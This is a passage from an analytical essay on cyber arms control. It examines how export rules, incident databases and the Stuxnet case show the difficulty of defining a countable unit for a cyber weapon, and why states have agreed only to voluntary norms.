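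In the attack on the water companies, the 2013 text would cover the framework but not the exploit, the 36 implants or the component that stops the pumps. Herr and Rosenzweig noticed that the second condition in the definition describes payloads and exploits fairly well. They most wanted to regulate these two parts, but the Wassenaar members left both off the list.

### Objections and revisions

The members apparently left malware off the list so that researchers could keep exchanging samples. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security...*, supported that aim but thought the text would defeat it. In their view, it treats a programming technique as evidence of bad intent, though antivirus products, remote management tools and operating systems also change the way other programs run.

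One of their examples is Detours, a Microsoft library that intercepts a program's normal operation so engineers can monitor, debug or repair it. They argue that Detours is both intrusion software and a controlled tool for making such software. They give little weight to the first condition, even though an ordinary debugging library isn't obviously designed to escape detection or defeat safeguards.

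Bratus and colleagues' argument about research tools is harder to answer. Computer scientists were developing programs that automatically find flaws and write exploits for them, so that software makers could repair the most dangerous flaws first. The text controls such programs because they generate intrusion software. Bratus and colleagues also point out that researchers now learn from one another mainly by sharing these tools, so the freedom to exchange samples doesn't help them much.

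Ruohonen and Kimppa find the definition both too narrow and too broad. Many attacks don't make a program run instructions from outside, and for flaws in a program's logic it is hard to say what counts as an "externally provided" instruction.

Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, meaning software that sends out data it did not create, without the informed permission of the data's creator or the computer's user. This definition fits surveillance much better but would be useless for limiting destructive weapons, since a program that wipes a disk or stops a pump doesn't need to send anything out.

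The dispute became public in May 2015, when the U.S. Commerce Department proposed rules to carry out the 2013 changes. The department interpreted the changes as covering penetration-testing products that use intrusion software to find vulnerabilities. Google called the rules dangerously broad and vague, and security companies including FireEye formed a coalition against them. The department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, reports in *Information Security Controls* (2021) that it received almost 300 comments. Many commenters said the entries failed to describe the intended items accurately, that licensing would burden legitimate business, and that the control on technology could cripple research.

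The United States dropped the proposal and went back to renegotiate the Wassenaar text, which the members revised in December 2017. They replaced "operation" and "communication with" with the narrower phrase "command and control". They exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability to those who can fix it, or to respond to an incident. They also exempted software that only delivers updates authorised by the owner or administrator, provided the result is neither intrusion software nor a controlled tool.

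The 2022 edition of the list keeps those changes. Its two main entries cover software and equipment built or adapted for the "generation, command and control, or delivery" of intrusion software. The members have continued to update their lists, most recently in December 2025, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

The United States published its own version in October 2021. Law360's *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (2022) records that it took effect the following March and that a final rule with clarifications followed. Companies can export the listed items to most destinations without applying for a licence, but they need one for exports to many foreign governments and to some private buyers in certain countries. They also need one if they have reason to know that the buyer will use the item on someone's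 system without permission.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance for exporters, *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022), narrows the category further. Exploits remain outside the rule, although military ones may fall under the Munitions List. Published software is exempt, so Metasploit, a popular open-source framework for penetration testing, would seem to be exempt too. Some programs are intrusion software and also control other intrusion software. The guidance classifies these as intrusion software, which the rule does not cover. An implant that relays orders to other implants could be one such program.

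### Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike, a commercial framework first developed in 2012, shows how difficult it is to decide which frameworks to count. Security teams buy it to imitate a skilled intruder and find out whether a client's defenders notice, and a more realistic imitation makes a better test. Its current owner, the American company Fortra, says the product "aspires to differ little from the advanced threat malware it emulates".

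Criminals want the same realism. In 2021 attackers used an unauthorised copy to attack Ireland's public health service. Microsoft reports that the attackers hijacked more than 80 percent of the service's IT system and forced the organisation of over 100,000 people offline. Over two years, criminals used such copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices.

Technical features can't distinguish a tester's copy from a criminal's, so the seller screens customers instead. The original developer described one case on the Cobalt Strike blog. A request for a trial copy appeared to come from a detective in a small police department, and the company refused because it couldn't see why the department would need one. The email address turned out to belong to an internet-connected photocopier, and the company concluded that someone had broken into the department's network. Such screening can stop a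 clumsy impostor, but a government that wanted the product for attacks could apply through a real security firm.

Cobalt Strike also isn't on the American list of intrusion-software tools. Its maker, Fortra, says the Commerce Department classified it as an encryption product before the 2021 rule. The department's guidance keeps such classifications in place as long as the encryption works. If the maker removed the encryption, a framework like this could move to the intrusion-software list, although it would be no more dangerous. A treaty that counted only the items on that list would miss one of the best-known attack frameworks.

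If the parties agreed to include Cobalt Strike anyway, they would still have to choose what to count. It is one item if they count products, however many people use it, but counting the servers that run it would give a much higher figure. SecurityWeek reports that a police operation Europol announced in July 2024 took down nearly 600 servers linked to crime, and that number doesn't include paying customers' servers.

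Counting licensed copies looks more promising, because Fortra marks every file that a licensed copy generates with an identifier for the customer. This identifier is the closest software equivalent to those that New START's parties put on their missiles. But it shows only who bought the product, not how many copies the buyer has made. A pirated copy would carry the original customer's identifier, or none if someone had removed it.

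Fortra has evidence that enforcement can reduce misuse. It announced in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies in use had fallen by 80 percent in two years, The Record reported in *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. Fortra, Microsoft and a health-sector security group had been seizing internet domains and getting servers shut down. But the figure covers only copies that investigators saw in use. A criminal whose server is shut down still has the software, as would a state that had promised to give it up.

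### Why an export definition doesn't give a count

The Wassenaar text works fairly well for licensing because an official only has to decide whether this company may send this item to this customer. The official must be able to tell whether the item is controlled, but doesn't need to decide whether two copies count as one item or two. If a company sells a framework to a foreign ministry, the licensing decision is the same whether the ministry installs it on one server or fifty.

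Licensing can also work with a definition that is too broad, because officials can correct it with exemptions. The American rule lists the tools and then exempts most sales of them. Under an arms limit, a definition that is too broad makes the total wrong, and an exemption for friendly buyers wouldn't help, because the same framework would count in one country and not in another.

The lists also leave much to each government's interpretation. Ruohonen and Kimppa note that the European Union copied the term "intrusion software" into its own rules in 2018, while the United States was still trying to get rid of it. Exporting countries can tolerate that difference, but two rivals that had each promised to hold no more than five frameworks would accuse each other of cheating if they interpreted "framework" differently.

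The numbers in export records are counts of transactions. To estimate the burden of its 2021 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security counted 980 shipments in 2020 in the existing product categories that the rule affected, of which 120 would need a licence. It had no shipment data for the new intrusion-software entries, so it extrapolated from the value of all American exports of telecom, computer and information services. Fortra reports every export sale of Cobalt Strike to the U.S. government, so the government has a tally of foreign customers but not of domestic ones.

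A state's own frameworks wouldn't appear in these records. Under the agency's guidance, running a penetration-testing tool from a server in the United States is not an export, even if the client is abroad. An intelligence agency could write its own framework and run it from computers at home, attacking targets worldwide without exporting the framework.

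## Counting operations, with Stuxnet counted in every unit

Each unit so far has been a tool or part of one, so it misses attacks that don't need that tool. An operation includes whatever the attackers used, so a break-in counts as one operation whether it relied on a stolen password or three zero-days. Researchers have also been counting operations by country for more than a decade, so negotiators would have some practical experience to learn from.

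Schulze (2022) points out in *Quantifying Cyber Conflict* that estimates of the number of incidents range from thousands to billions a year, depending on who is counting. Traffic floods alone number in the millions. Nobody can count every incident, so each database begins with a rule about which ones to include.

### How three databases define an entry

The Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Data (DCID), which American political scientists have been compiling since 2010, has the narrowest scope. It covers only attacks between pairs of states ("dyads") that are established rivals. According to Valeriano and Maness (2018), in *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data*, a government must have launched or sanctioned the attack, and the target must be a government body or a private organisation important to the state, such as a power grid, a defence contractor or a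 major news outlet. They require at least two verifiable sources that blame a state, and they wait at least a year before coding a year's events so that the evidence has time to settle.

The *Cyber Operations Tracker* of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also covers only state-sponsored activity, but it includes operations with only a suspected link to a state. Valeriano and Maness call this problematic. In the version they examined, the attacker's affiliation was blank in 105 entries and qualified with "believed to be" or "possibly" in another 37. Together, these entries made up 74 percent of the list.

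That figure probably overstates the doubt. *Cyber Threats and Crisis Early Warning* (Riedl and Runge, 2025) notes that the tracker records the hacking group and the sponsoring state in separate fields. A blank affiliation may therefore mean only that nobody has named the group.

The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), led by the University of Heidelberg, uses broader criteria. Its *Codebook 1.2* (2023) covers attacks by states, attacks by other groups with political goals, and attacks on political targets or critical infrastructure. The attackers must have compromised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, so a foiled attempt counts only if they got into the network first.

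Schulze, who helped create EuRepoC, writes that after long debate the team decided to include operations that drew a policy response, entered political debate, hit political targets or did a lot of damage. This is a sensible way to find the incidents that matter to diplomats, but it would be a poor rule for a treaty because a victim could raise its rival's total by imposing sanctions.

The databases are less precise about where one entry ends and the next begins. DCID separates *incidents*, which Valeriano and Maness say can last hours, days or weeks, from *disputes*, larger campaigns that can contain several incidents. But according to the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, one operation in DCID can include many different attacks. Klovak (2026), in *How does the size of the state's winning coalition affect its behaviour*, found that a single entry may cover thousands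 of events over several years or one event on one day.

EuRepoC's *Glossary* defines an incident as a single successful breach, an operation as one or more uses of information technology against a computer system to achieve an operational goal, and a campaign as a series of related operations with a shared strategic objective. EuRepoC's database has one row per incident, and one incident can have several victims.

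The Council on Foreign Relations publishes no rule for merging incidents in its tracker of state-sponsored cyber operations. The tracker launched with almost two hundred entries, as described in *Tracking State-Sponsored Cyber Operations*, and some of them were hacking groups rather than operations.

For the campaign against the twelve water companies, EuRepoC's definition of an incident suggests twelve entries, but a coder could also list twelve victims in one row. DCID could record one incident, twelve incidents in one dispute, or nothing if the two countries were not established rivals. The tracker could list one entry or twelve.

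Some researchers think the campaign is the better unit. *Cyber campaigns and strategic outcomes* argues that states mostly compete through linked operations that add up to a strategic result without an armed attack. *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (2026) proposes measuring escalation by campaign, partly because incident counts are hard to compare. These researchers may well be right about strategy, but a campaign is harder to count than a break-in because the analyst has to work out whether several break-ins served the same objective.

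### How far the totals differ

The three databases cover different years, so yearly averages are fairer to compare than totals. The DCID figures come from the Modern War Institute, those for the tracker from Riedl and Runge, and those for EuRepoC from its *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*.

| Database | Entries | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCID, version 2.0 | 433 | 2000–2020 | 21 |
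| Cyber Operations Tracker | 917 | 2005–May 2025 | 45 |
| EuRepoC, version 1.3 | 3,416 | 2000–2024 | 137 |

Even the averages are rough, because recorded attacks have become more frequent and DCID stops in 2020. The dates covered account for some of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain a difference of more than six to one between DCID and EuRepoC, whose rules admit many attacks that DCID leaves out.

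Similar totals wouldn't prove much either. In 2018, DCID listed 192 incidents for 2000 to 2014. The tracker also had about 192 entries, judging by the percentages Valeriano and Maness give, but it covered 2005 to 2017 and used looser rules.

Riedl and Runge tried to match entries across the tracker, EuRepoC and a much larger University of Maryland database, which includes ordinary crime and had 14,557 events by May 2025. Using start dates alone, they found no matches among the three. Differences in dating probably explain this more than differences in which events were recorded, since they did identify some attacks that appear in both EuRepoC and the Maryland database. EuRepoC dates an attack from the first access or attempt, such as the arrival of a deceptive email, while another database may only have the date when the damage appeared.

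A total can also jump when the counting rules change, and a diplomat who sees only the graph might mistake the jump for escalation. EuRepoC's *Cyber Conflict Briefing April 2023* (2023) reported about 88 operations in March and 63 in April, against a long-run average of 48. It attributed the increase since February mainly to a rule change in March, when EuRepoC began recording every attack on critical infrastructure, whether or not it had a political or governmental link.

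Counting victims instead of operations can even reverse a trend. In *Cyber Activity Balance 2025*, Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger (2026) used EuRepoC's data to show that operations fell 15 percent in 2025, from 211 to 179, while the number of EU targets affected rose 9 percent, from 357 to 388. Counts from EuRepoC's own files differ in a similar way, because the dyadic version repeats an incident for each country affected.

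### A record of conduct

A count of operations is most useful for checking whether a state has kept a promise about its behaviour. In 2015, American officials discovered that Chinese hackers had stolen the personal data of more than 20 million federal employees and contractors. That September, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that their countries would stop stealing each other's intellectual property. Valeriano and Maness cite a report that China then drastically reduced its cyber espionage against the United States.

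An analyst can test such a promise without an inventory of Chinese software by comparing the number of known operations before and after it, as long as the counting rules stay the same. But a drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the number would also fall if the hackers had become better at hiding.

The same count can't be used to limit the weapons states hold. An operation is an event, like a missile launch, and a country that has never launched a missile may still own a thousand. Klovak's version of the DCID data covers 174 countries from 2007 to 2020, and only 16 of them appear as attackers. Some of the other 158 probably had no serious capability, but others may have had one and not used it, or used it without anyone finding out.

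Klovak's statistical model tries to separate these possibilities. Each entry in the data covers a pair of countries in a given year, and more than 99 percent of the entries are zeros. The model treats some zeros as cases where an attack was never realistic and others as cases where one was plausible but no record exists. This is a reasonable way to study averages across many countries, but an inspector could not use it to determine which kind of zero a particular country had reported.

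States could cap operations instead of tools, at five a year for example. They would then learn about violations late and might have to revise their findings. When hackers attacked the French broadcaster TV5 Monde in 2015, they seemed to be terrorists calling themselves the Cyber Caliphate. Months later, it emerged that French intelligence suspected Russia. Under an annual cap, the attack would first have been recorded as terrorism and later added to Russia's total for 2015. The Council on Foreign Relations uses the case to explain why its entries may change, and EuRepoC's *Methodology* describes its coding as a continuous process of revision.

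Databases also differ on who was responsible. For an attack on India's power grid in November 2020, Riedl and Runge found that the Maryland database names RedEcho, a Chinese group, while EuRepoC lists the attacker as unknown. For a traffic flood against Ukrainian government websites in February 2021, EuRepoC lists the attackers as Russian, while the Maryland database does not identify them. Each government would have reason to prefer the database that attributes fewer attacks to it.

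Undiscovered operations are a bigger problem because they distort some countries' counts more than others. A state with skilled hackers can have a lower count than one whose hackers keep getting caught. Valeriano and Maness argue that enough information eventually surfaces to give a representative sample of all cyber activity. This seems too optimistic, since the operations that surface are probably more conspicuous than the ones that don't. Valeriano and Maness themselves consider failed attempts and unknown zero-days difficult, if not impossible, to observe.

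Counts also depend on the victim's language. The Council on Foreign Relations says its tracker over-reports attacks on countries where English is widely spoken. Harry, Entrikin and Lucyshyn (2026) describe a similar effect in *The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database 2.0*. The American share of their recorded events was 48.8 percent for 2014 to 2024. It dropped to 36.9 percent from the start of 2025, when they began collecting reports from news sources in more than 65 languages. They think the drop reflects better coverage of other countries, not a real shift in the attacks.

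Finally, one operation can matter far more than another. Espionage makes up 61 percent of DCID's incidents, simple disruption 28 percent, and attacks meant to degrade a target's capabilities about 11 percent. The database therefore rates severity from one to ten, and no incident has scored above six. EuRepoC scores intensity on a scale that goes up to 15. Both scores help researchers compare incidents, but a coder can assign them only after seeing what happened. A limit on the number of operations would mostly restrict spying, and it would count the theft of a few emails the same as the sabotage of a nuclear plant.

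### One case in every unit

Stuxnet is a good case for comparing the units because analysts have studied it closely. It reached Windows computers at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, probably on USB sticks, since the control network had no direct connection to the internet. It then changed the instructions of the plant's industrial controllers through the Siemens software that engineers use to program them.

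Stuxnet's developers designed two ways to sabotage centrifuges. An early version closed valves, which raised the gas pressure inside them. Later versions changed the speed of the rotors. In both cases the operators saw normal readings, so they had little reason to suspect the software. Riedl and Runge note that the United States and Israel are usually suspected of being responsible.

The counts of operations and campaigns below come from Valeriano and Maness. The other totals and the technical details come from general knowledge, not the original technical reports. They are good enough to show the scale of the differences, but anyone who needs an exact number would need to check those reports.

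| Unit | Stuxnet's total | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Malware families | 1 | Treating the early version as a separate family |
| Known versions | 4 | The discovery of another version |
| Different files | More than 3,000 | How many copies analysts collected |
| Infected computers | About 100,000 | The date of the count |
| Zero-days | 4 | Excluding a flaw that a magazine had already described |
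| Propagation methods | About 6 | Grouping similar methods together |
| Destructive payloads | 2 | Excluding the one that later versions left inactive |
| Complete assemblies | 2 | Counting each version separately, which gives 4 |
| Operations | 1 | Splitting the valve and rotor attacks |
| Campaigns | 1 | Separating the sabotage from related spying |
| Related tools with shared code | At least 3, including Stuxnet | How much shared code makes two tools related |

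Most of the totals for Stuxnet lie between one and six. Whether it used three zero-days or four would make little difference to a national total. Counting copies produces much larger numbers. The same program counts as more than 3,000 weapons if the unit is each distinct file, and about 100,000 if the unit is each infected computer.

The number of files is high because each copy of Stuxnet stored, inside its own file, a log of the computers it had passed through. The file and its hash therefore changed as it spread, even though the attack it carried stayed the same. A limit based on hashes would have counted these copies as separate weapons.

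Counting assemblies can also give a large number, depending on the rule. The table gives two, one for each kind of sabotage. A treaty that counted every possible combination of parts would give 48 (6 propagation methods × 4 zero-days × 2 payloads), though the developers built only a few of these.

It is not clear that Stuxnet should count as a single operation. Valeriano and Maness classify it as one incident within a dispute called Olympic Games, which also contains the espionage incidents Duqu and Flame. But the known versions of Stuxnet date from at least 2007 to 2010, far longer than the hours, days or weeks they give for an incident. A coder could reasonably record the valve attack and the rotor attack separately. And if the United States and Israel did carry out the attack together, a treaty would need a rule for whether to count one operation against each country or one shared between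 them.

### The damage at Natanz

The usual estimate is that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. This estimate is based largely on international inspectors' records, which show that Iran removed and replaced roughly that many in late 2009 and early 2010. The plant's centrifuges often broke for other reasons, so the exact number Stuxnet destroyed is uncertain.

None of the totals in the table corresponds to this damage. Nearly all of the 100,000 infected computers had no connection to a centrifuge, and Stuxnet's payload did nothing on them. The number of infections also kept climbing during 2010, after Iran had replaced most of the broken centrifuges.

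Zero-days are no better as a unit, because the early version of Stuxnet used none of the four Windows zero-days found in later versions. It spread through the project files that engineers share when they program controllers, and it still carried a payload designed to wreck centrifuges. Under a ceiling on zero-days, that version would have counted as zero for Windows flaws, though a flaw in the Siemens software might still have counted.

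The number of payloads shows how many kinds of sabotage were possible, but not how much of each kind took place. If Iran had connected twice as many centrifuges to the affected controllers, Stuxnet might have destroyed twice as many, but every total in the table would be the same.

A better measure would be the number of controllers on which the payload ran, which is close to what Baiardi and Sammartino call a weapon's power. But that number would have to be multiplied by the number of centrifuges attached to each controller, which Iran's engineers decided when they built the plant.

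## Why states have not agreed on a unit

No treaty specifies what counts as one cyber weapon. Some researchers think this is because cyber weapons aren't separate objects and so can't be counted. Others think states could find a unit but would rather not be bound by one. Supporters of a treaty reply that negotiators could simply choose a unit, as earlier negotiators chose the minimum weight for a vehicle to count as a tank.

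All of these explanations can be partly true, but they have different implications. A better definition won't produce a treaty if states are unwilling, and even friendly governments couldn't write a numerical limit if there is nothing to count.

### Whether there is anything to count

Benincasa (2026) argues in *Cyber (Dis)armament in Practice* that cyber capabilities are assemblages, combinations of parts that achieve little separately. The paper uses a framework from the researcher Max Smeets with five components: people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation. The people include linguists, planners and lawyers as well as programmers. Infrastructure includes databases of targets and "cyber ranges", the networks on which teams rehearse. Organisation means the rules and routines that coordinate the other four.

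In the water company example, the team needs an exploit, someone who can read the company's documents, someone who understands pumps, and probably a copy of the control system to practise on. If another state stole all the team's files but had no such people or practice system, it might not be able to stop a single pump. The two states would still be equal in a count of files. Benincasa concludes that cyber capabilities, unlike warheads, cannot be counted.

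The description is convincing, but the conclusion is slightly too strong. A missile submarine is also an assemblage, and under SALT I the United States and the Soviet Union counted its launch tubes but not its crew, its home port or the officers who give it orders. This worked because launch tubes take a long time to build, are hard to hide, and are needed to launch the missiles.

None of the five cyber components has all of these properties. An exploit isn't essential, as Benincasa acknowledges, because attackers can also get in by deceiving people or finding a badly configured system. Anyone can copy a tool. People are easy to count on a payroll, but a state can hire contractors, and its linguists may spend most of their time on other work. The argument shows that no single component is a good proxy for the whole, which is a weaker claim than that counting is impossible, though the difference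 may not matter much to a negotiator.

In *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, Borghard and Lonergan (2018) of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point ask how a state could count virtual weapons that nobody can destroy and that their owner could keep regenerating. They also note that some cyber weapons lack "universal lethality" because they work only against particular systems. Two states with fifty tools each would therefore not necessarily be equally strong. Borghard and Lonergan think the skill of a state's hackers may be easier to measure than its stock of code, but they doubt that anyone could write or enforce a limit on skill.

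Borghard and Lonergan are right that deleting a file does not prove a weapon is gone, since its owner may have another copy. But exploits lose their usefulness as software makers fix the flaws behind them, whatever their holders intend. Benincasa calls this arguably the most important difference from conventional arms.

### Why states may not want a unit

Even with a good unit, each side would have to check the other's total. Borghard and Lonergan explain that inspectors would need access to all of a government's networks, because its programmers could develop malware almost anywhere. The inspectors would then learn where those networks were weak.

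Satellites could count missile silos from a distance, but the nearest equivalent for cyber weapons would be hacking into a rival's networks to look for them. The rival couldn't tell whether the intruders were checking compliance, spying for other reasons or preparing an attack, and it might respond as if they were attacking.

The objection that inspections would expose secrets is about verification, and it doesn't show that no countable unit exists. Under New START, inspectors entered secret sites, but covers over the warheads let them count without seeing the design. Nobody has found a similar way to let inspectors count the weapons on a whole computer network without exposing its secrets. ExTRUST, a system for comparing states' lists of exploits, keeps the contents of each list hidden but can't establish whether a list is complete.

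Espionage adds to what a state would lose by giving up exploits. Benincasa points out that states use the same vulnerabilities for disruptive attacks and for routine intelligence work. Unlike scrapping a hundred intercontinental missiles, giving up a hundred exploits might end a state's access to foreign networks it had been reading for years, possibly including the ones it needed to watch for cheating.

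Punishing violations would also be difficult. Borghard and Lonergan note that a state may discover a violation long after it happened, which weakens any deterrent effect of the response. The state would have to convince the other parties that the violation had occurred. If the damage was only virtual, the state would also struggle to find a proportionate penalty outside cyberspace.

States also disagree about what a treaty should cover. Western governments tend to focus on protecting networks and information systems, and they defend the free flow of information. According to Benincasa, China and Russia also want to control content they consider a threat to social or political stability. In their usage, an "information weapon" can therefore be a message as well as a piece of malware.

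Suppose hackers use one implant to steal 3,000 emails from a foreign ministry, and a news site then publishes them. A treaty limited to networks might count the implant but not the published emails. A treaty on information weapons might cover the publication too, and the parties would have to decide whether it was one weapon or 3,000. Such a treaty might also cover a foreign broadcaster that had never hacked anyone. States disagree about whether a government may treat a news article as a weapon. Better technical tests wouldn't settle this, because both sides can recognise a news article.

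The disagreement was visible at the United Nations in October 2018, when Russia and the United States submitted rival proposals on state behaviour in cyberspace. *Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace* (Reinhold, 2023) describes both. Russia's proposal, which 26 other countries, including China, supported, emphasised a state's right to examine and regulate the information on its national part of the internet. The American proposal, with 35 supporters, opposed new claims of sovereignty that would conflict with free speech. Both endorsed the UN's earlier work on norms, so the two camps could agree on some rules of conduct while disagreeing about what to control.

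### Choosing a unit anyway

Supporters of a binding convention argue that other treaties have overcome the same obstacles. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention manage dual use through detailed prohibitions, national reporting and intrusive inspections, and they have revised their lists as the chemical industry changed. States can also agree on limits before a technology is mature. In 1967 they agreed not to place weapons of mass destruction in outer space, before any state had done so. On this view, having a clear line matters more than exactly where it is drawn, which fits the experience of the older arms treaties.

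But these supporters propose prohibiting certain acts, such as the first use of cyber weapons or attacks on civilian targets. They accept that it would be hard to define a cyber weapon before anyone deploys it, and nearly impossible to monitor what states possess.

Investigators would instead check compliance after an attack. An international body could pool the evidence, much as the nuclear test ban treaty provides for 337 monitoring facilities whose data all members can use. Supporters think this delay is acceptable because a cyberattack is unlikely to do as much irreversible damage as a nuclear strike, so the victim has time to find out who was responsible. That seems reasonable for most attacks. But the convention wouldn't limit how many weapons anyone holds, so this case for it doesn't supply a unit for counting them.

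States would come closer to choosing a unit if they listed specific weapons, as the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention do, but such a list would suit software badly. Sarin is always the same molecule, so an entry for it stays useful, whereas an entry for Stuxnet would cover a program that its owners probably have no further use for. And if a public entry described a secret exploit precisely enough for an inspector to recognise it, the maker of the targeted software could use the description to fix the flaw, which would ruin the weapon that the state had declared.

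In *Keep Dreaming*, Burgers and Robinson (2018) reject cyber arms control altogether. They adopt Rid and McBurney's definition of a cyber weapon near the start, then argue that control would fail even with that definition.

Some argue that a state that restricted zero-day research on its own would only hurt itself. The research helps defenders as well as attackers, so restrictions would burden the domestic security industry and drive skilled people abroad. They also argue that a treaty among many states wouldn't work, because each would have reason to cheat and the others couldn't reliably trace an attack to its source.

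Burgers and Robinson also think that controlling these weapons would mean controlling knowledge. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption as though it were a munition. The developer of PGP, an encryption program covered by the restrictions, published its entire source code as a book, and another opponent printed encryption code on a T-shirt. Even defence spreads knowledge of how to attack, because when Apple releases a security update for the iPhone, researchers compare it with the previous version to work out which flaws it fixes.

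These are good arguments against controlling research and trade, but some are weaker against a limit on military stockpiles. The encryption code spread because its developers wanted everyone to have it, but a state would try to keep its payload secret. Burgers and Robinson's claim that accurate attribution is impossible also looks too strong now. Investigators regularly name the states behind attacks, although this often takes months and governments may dispute the result. The incentive to cheat is harder to dismiss, since a state could hide a forbidden exploit for years without using it.

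### What ten experts thought

For *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control*, Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter (2023) reviewed the academic literature to identify the main obstacles, then asked ten experts from Germany, the United States and Switzerland why there is no agreement. The interviews took place in December 2021 and January 2022 and followed a prepared guide, with room for follow-up questions. The experts included researchers on arms control and cybersecurity, and people involved in making policy.

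The study is also a chapter of Reinhold's dissertation, which describes the analysis in detail. The researchers transcribed the interviews and labelled each relevant passage with the obstacle it concerned. They prepared 13 labels from the literature and added six as they read. They applied two labels, for political obstacles and for the lack of definitions, much more often than the others.

More than half of the experts raised the lack of a definition. One said, "For me, there are no cyberweapons in that sense", arguing that a weapon uses physical force and a cyber weapon is only a script. Another thought a definition was possible but extremely hard to write, because technical specifications hardly show whether a tool is good or bad.

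Reinhold and his co-authors found that the experts gave political will more weight than the literature did, and suggest that international cooperation may have deteriorated since the older publications, many of which date from before 2017. Several experts described governments as still exploring what cyber tools can do for them. One expected governments to refuse a treaty for fear that competitors would sign it and cheat.

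The experts' answers also depended on the question. They tended to cite definitions and political will when interviewers asked about the main obstacles in general, but talked more about verification and dual use when discussing how a treaty would work in practice. An expert's view of the biggest obstacle may therefore depend on whether they are imagining the start of negotiations or the first inspection.

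The results are useful as a record of informed opinion, but they can't show how much each obstacle contributes. The sample was only ten people, most with a background in political science and all from the Global North. Some had written literature that the researchers reviewed, so the two sources of evidence overlap. No second person labelled the transcripts independently. The interview guide, which Reinhold and colleagues published as an appendix, includes a question that mentions "the difficulty of defining a cyberweapon". If the interviewers read that part aloud, they may have prompted some of the answers they later counted.

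The researchers asked whether methods from the Chemical Weapons Convention could be adapted, including its lists, inspectors and purpose test. One expert didn't see how cyber prohibitions could work without a purpose test, but admitted that purpose is always hard to establish. Another thought it more realistic for the capable states to agree on which targets are acceptable.

Reinhold and his co-authors conclude that states should ban certain actions, because regulating the weapons or the technology won't work. A ban on actions would avoid the problem of dual use and wouldn't become outdated whenever the tools changed. But it would need a reliable way to identify who carried out an attack. They don't expect such a ban to be easy politically, and one expert thought only non-binding rules were possible for now.

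Pleil works at the business school ESMT Berlin, which publicised the results in a press release. ESMT Berlin's *Sanction the use of cyberweapons, not the weapons themselves* (2024) says, "You can ban nuclear weapons, but you cannot ban USB sticks or computers." The comparison doesn't prove much, because a cyber treaty wouldn't have to ban computers, just as the Chemical Weapons Convention didn't ban chlorine.

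The Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control* also favours regulating behaviour and outcomes, and recommends separate measures for particular threats instead of one comprehensive agreement. It cites the interview study as a source for the advice, so it isn't independent support.

### What diplomats have agreed instead

So far, diplomacy has mostly followed the approach these researchers recommend. Since 2004, the UN has convened groups of governmental experts on the security of information technology. In 2013 one group affirmed that international law applies in cyberspace. Another agreed in 2015 on 11 voluntary norms of responsible behaviour, which the UN's member states later endorsed.

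The passages that Reinhold reproduces from the 2015 report mostly concern acts and targets. States should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure, knowingly support others who do, or harm the systems of another state's authorised emergency response teams, which handle serious computer incidents. One passage concerns tools. States should take reasonable steps to prevent the spread of malicious ones. That requires some idea of which tools are malicious, but states can accept a voluntary commitment to "reasonable steps" without agreeing on which tools it covers.

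The next group of experts failed to agree in 2017. According to Benincasa, China and Russia rejected references to self-defence, countermeasures and the law of war, arguing that such language could legitimise the militarisation of cyberspace. The dispute was about how states may respond to attacks, not how to define or count weapons.

The UN then opened the discussion to all its members through a working group, which produced a consensus report in 2021. A second working group, which ran from 2021 to 2025, established a permanent mechanism for states to discuss responsible behaviour. That mechanism began work in 2026. Benincasa notes that neither the expert groups nor the working groups produced concrete arrangements for how states find, keep or disclose vulnerabilities.

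Regional bodies have concentrated on communication. The OSCE adopted voluntary measures in 2013 and 2016 under which participating states name official contacts for computer incidents, update the details every year and report changes within 30 days. The measures also encourage work on shared terminology. They could help prevent a misunderstanding during a crisis, and they don't require anyone to reveal an exploit.

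The Pall Mall Process, a non-binding British and French initiative, deals more directly with the trade in hacking tools. Its participants discuss principles for developing, buying and using "cyber intrusion capabilities", including the markets for vulnerabilities and exploits. They have produced a code of practice for states that refers to vulnerability management, and as of May 2026 a code for industry was expected to follow. Benincasa observes that the process deals with the components of an intrusion capability separately rather than treating the capability as a single object. That makes sense for a code of practice, which can set different expectations for a broker who sells exploits and a government that buys them, but it wouldn't give negotiators a total to limit.

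#### Disclosure as a substitute for a limit

Benincasa thinks that states can pursue a kind of disarmament by disclosing vulnerabilities. A government that reports a flaw to the software's maker weakens its own arsenal and that of any rival that knew about the flaw. It can do this without the partner that ExTRUST requires, and without deciding how many weapons a flaw counts as.

A government that discovers a flaw must either report it or keep it for espionage or attack. The United States has a formal procedure for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. According to Burgers and Robinson, the White House committed in 2014 to reducing its stock of exploits through this process, but WikiLeaks revealed in 2017 that the agencies central to the process had overridden or ignored it.

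Outsiders can see the software flaws that a government discloses but not the ones it keeps. A state could report a thousand minor flaws, keep its ten most useful, and appear very cooperative. The disclosures would make its rivals safer, but they would not know how many flaws it still held.

Disclosure also helps only people who install the fix, and Burgers and Robinson note that large organisations can leave known flaws in place for years or decades. Benincasa acknowledges that attacks would continue even if every state disclosed every flaw, because intruders have other ways in, such as tampering with a supplier's products.

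### How much of the failure the definition explains

States could ban attacks on one another's power grids without counting anything, yet they have agreed only to a voluntary norm against them. So the lack of a unit can't be the main reason there are so few binding rules for cyber conflict. It better explains the lack of numerical limits.

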